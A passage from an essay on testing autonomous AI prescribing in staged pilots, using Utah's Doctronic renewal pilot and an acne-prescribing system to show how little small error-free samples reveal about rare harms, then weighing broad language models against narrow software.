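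An earlier Utah pilot suggests that the stages can slow a company down, as they should. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. After about three months, the pilot was still in the first phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records no serious incidents in that time. The company itself graded the medical risk of the AI's reported disagreements with clinicians, and it graded none above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers did find weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit.

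### What 100 and 500 clean cases can show

If each patient in the acne pilot gets one prescription and no errors occur, the failure-free rule gives the figures in the middle column below. The last column gives the chance that a fault that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 would cause no harm during the stage.

| Cases without an error | Error rate is probably below | Chance that the 1-in-1,000 fault stays hidden |
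|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 600 (both stages) | 0.5% | 55% |

So a system with that fault would more likely than not show no serious harm in either stage. The first stage is even weaker evidence about the AI than this suggests, because physicians approve every prescription there, and the absence of harm reflects the AI and the physicians together. Only their disagreements measure the AI alone, and they do so best if the physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's.

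The agreement target is also less strict than it appears. If physicians would disagree with 7 per cent of the system's prescriptions in the long run, the system would have a 29 per cent chance of reaching 95 agreements in its first 100. Small groups of patients get very little testing. If one in 20 patients has a skin type that is rare in the training data, the first stage includes about five of them, and five cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of 45 per cent.

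Nolla has more evidence than this. It tested over 10,000 cases beforehand, and it reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in real cases. At that rate, 10,000 cases would produce fewer than 400 disagreements, and their seriousness would matter more than their number.

In the third stage, reviewers see a tenth of the prescriptions. They would need about 30,000 prescriptions, of which they would see 3,000, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000. The reviews of side effects and escalations will catch some errors sooner if patients report them.

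These numbers are reasonable for acne creams, because a poor choice usually means irritated skin or a few wasted weeks, and the patient can try something else. They would be less suitable for birth control, which KSL reports Nolla is exploring. Combined contraceptive pills cause blood clots in very roughly one user in 1,000 a year. Even if careless prescribing doubled that rate, there would be only about a one in seven chance of any clot occurring among 500 patients followed for eight weeks. A state that reused the same stages would learn almost nothing about the main danger. Regulators should base the number of patients in each stage on the harm they want to rule out, and for rare harms they will need other evidence, such as a fixed list of patients who must not receive the drug.

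### Broad competence and strange failures

Supporters of general-purpose models argue that broad knowledge helps a model handle unforeseen situations. MYCIN prescribed only an antibiotic for cholera, but a leading language model would almost certainly say to replace the patient's fluids first, even though nobody wrote a rule for the case. Models trained on broad data also handle distorted pictures better than earlier models did. On this view, confining a model to a form with a few fields prevents it from using the knowledge that made it worth using.

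The opposing view is that nobody can foresee where such a model will fail. A reader could check MYCIN's list of variables for gaps, but no such list exists for a language model. The difficulty of a task is not much help in predicting failure either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement of one model, but that combination would mislead an examiner used to human candidates.

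The supporters are probably right that these models fail less often in unfamiliar situations than narrow software with no relevant knowledge. But an assessor can't get a failure rate from their argument, and a good answer about cholera is weak evidence about the next case. The sceptics' argument is strongest when a model can act freely, because then even the kinds of harm are hard to list. It is much weaker when the output is one cream from a short list, because people can bound the harm without predicting the mistake.

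A designer can keep some of the model's breadth without relying on it. The notice reader could have an extra free-text field for anything unusual, which the pilot would see but the software that moves the landing point would never read. If the model reported there that a fuel truck would be parked beside the runway all week, the pilot would either have a useful warning or lose a little time looking for a truck that wasn't there.
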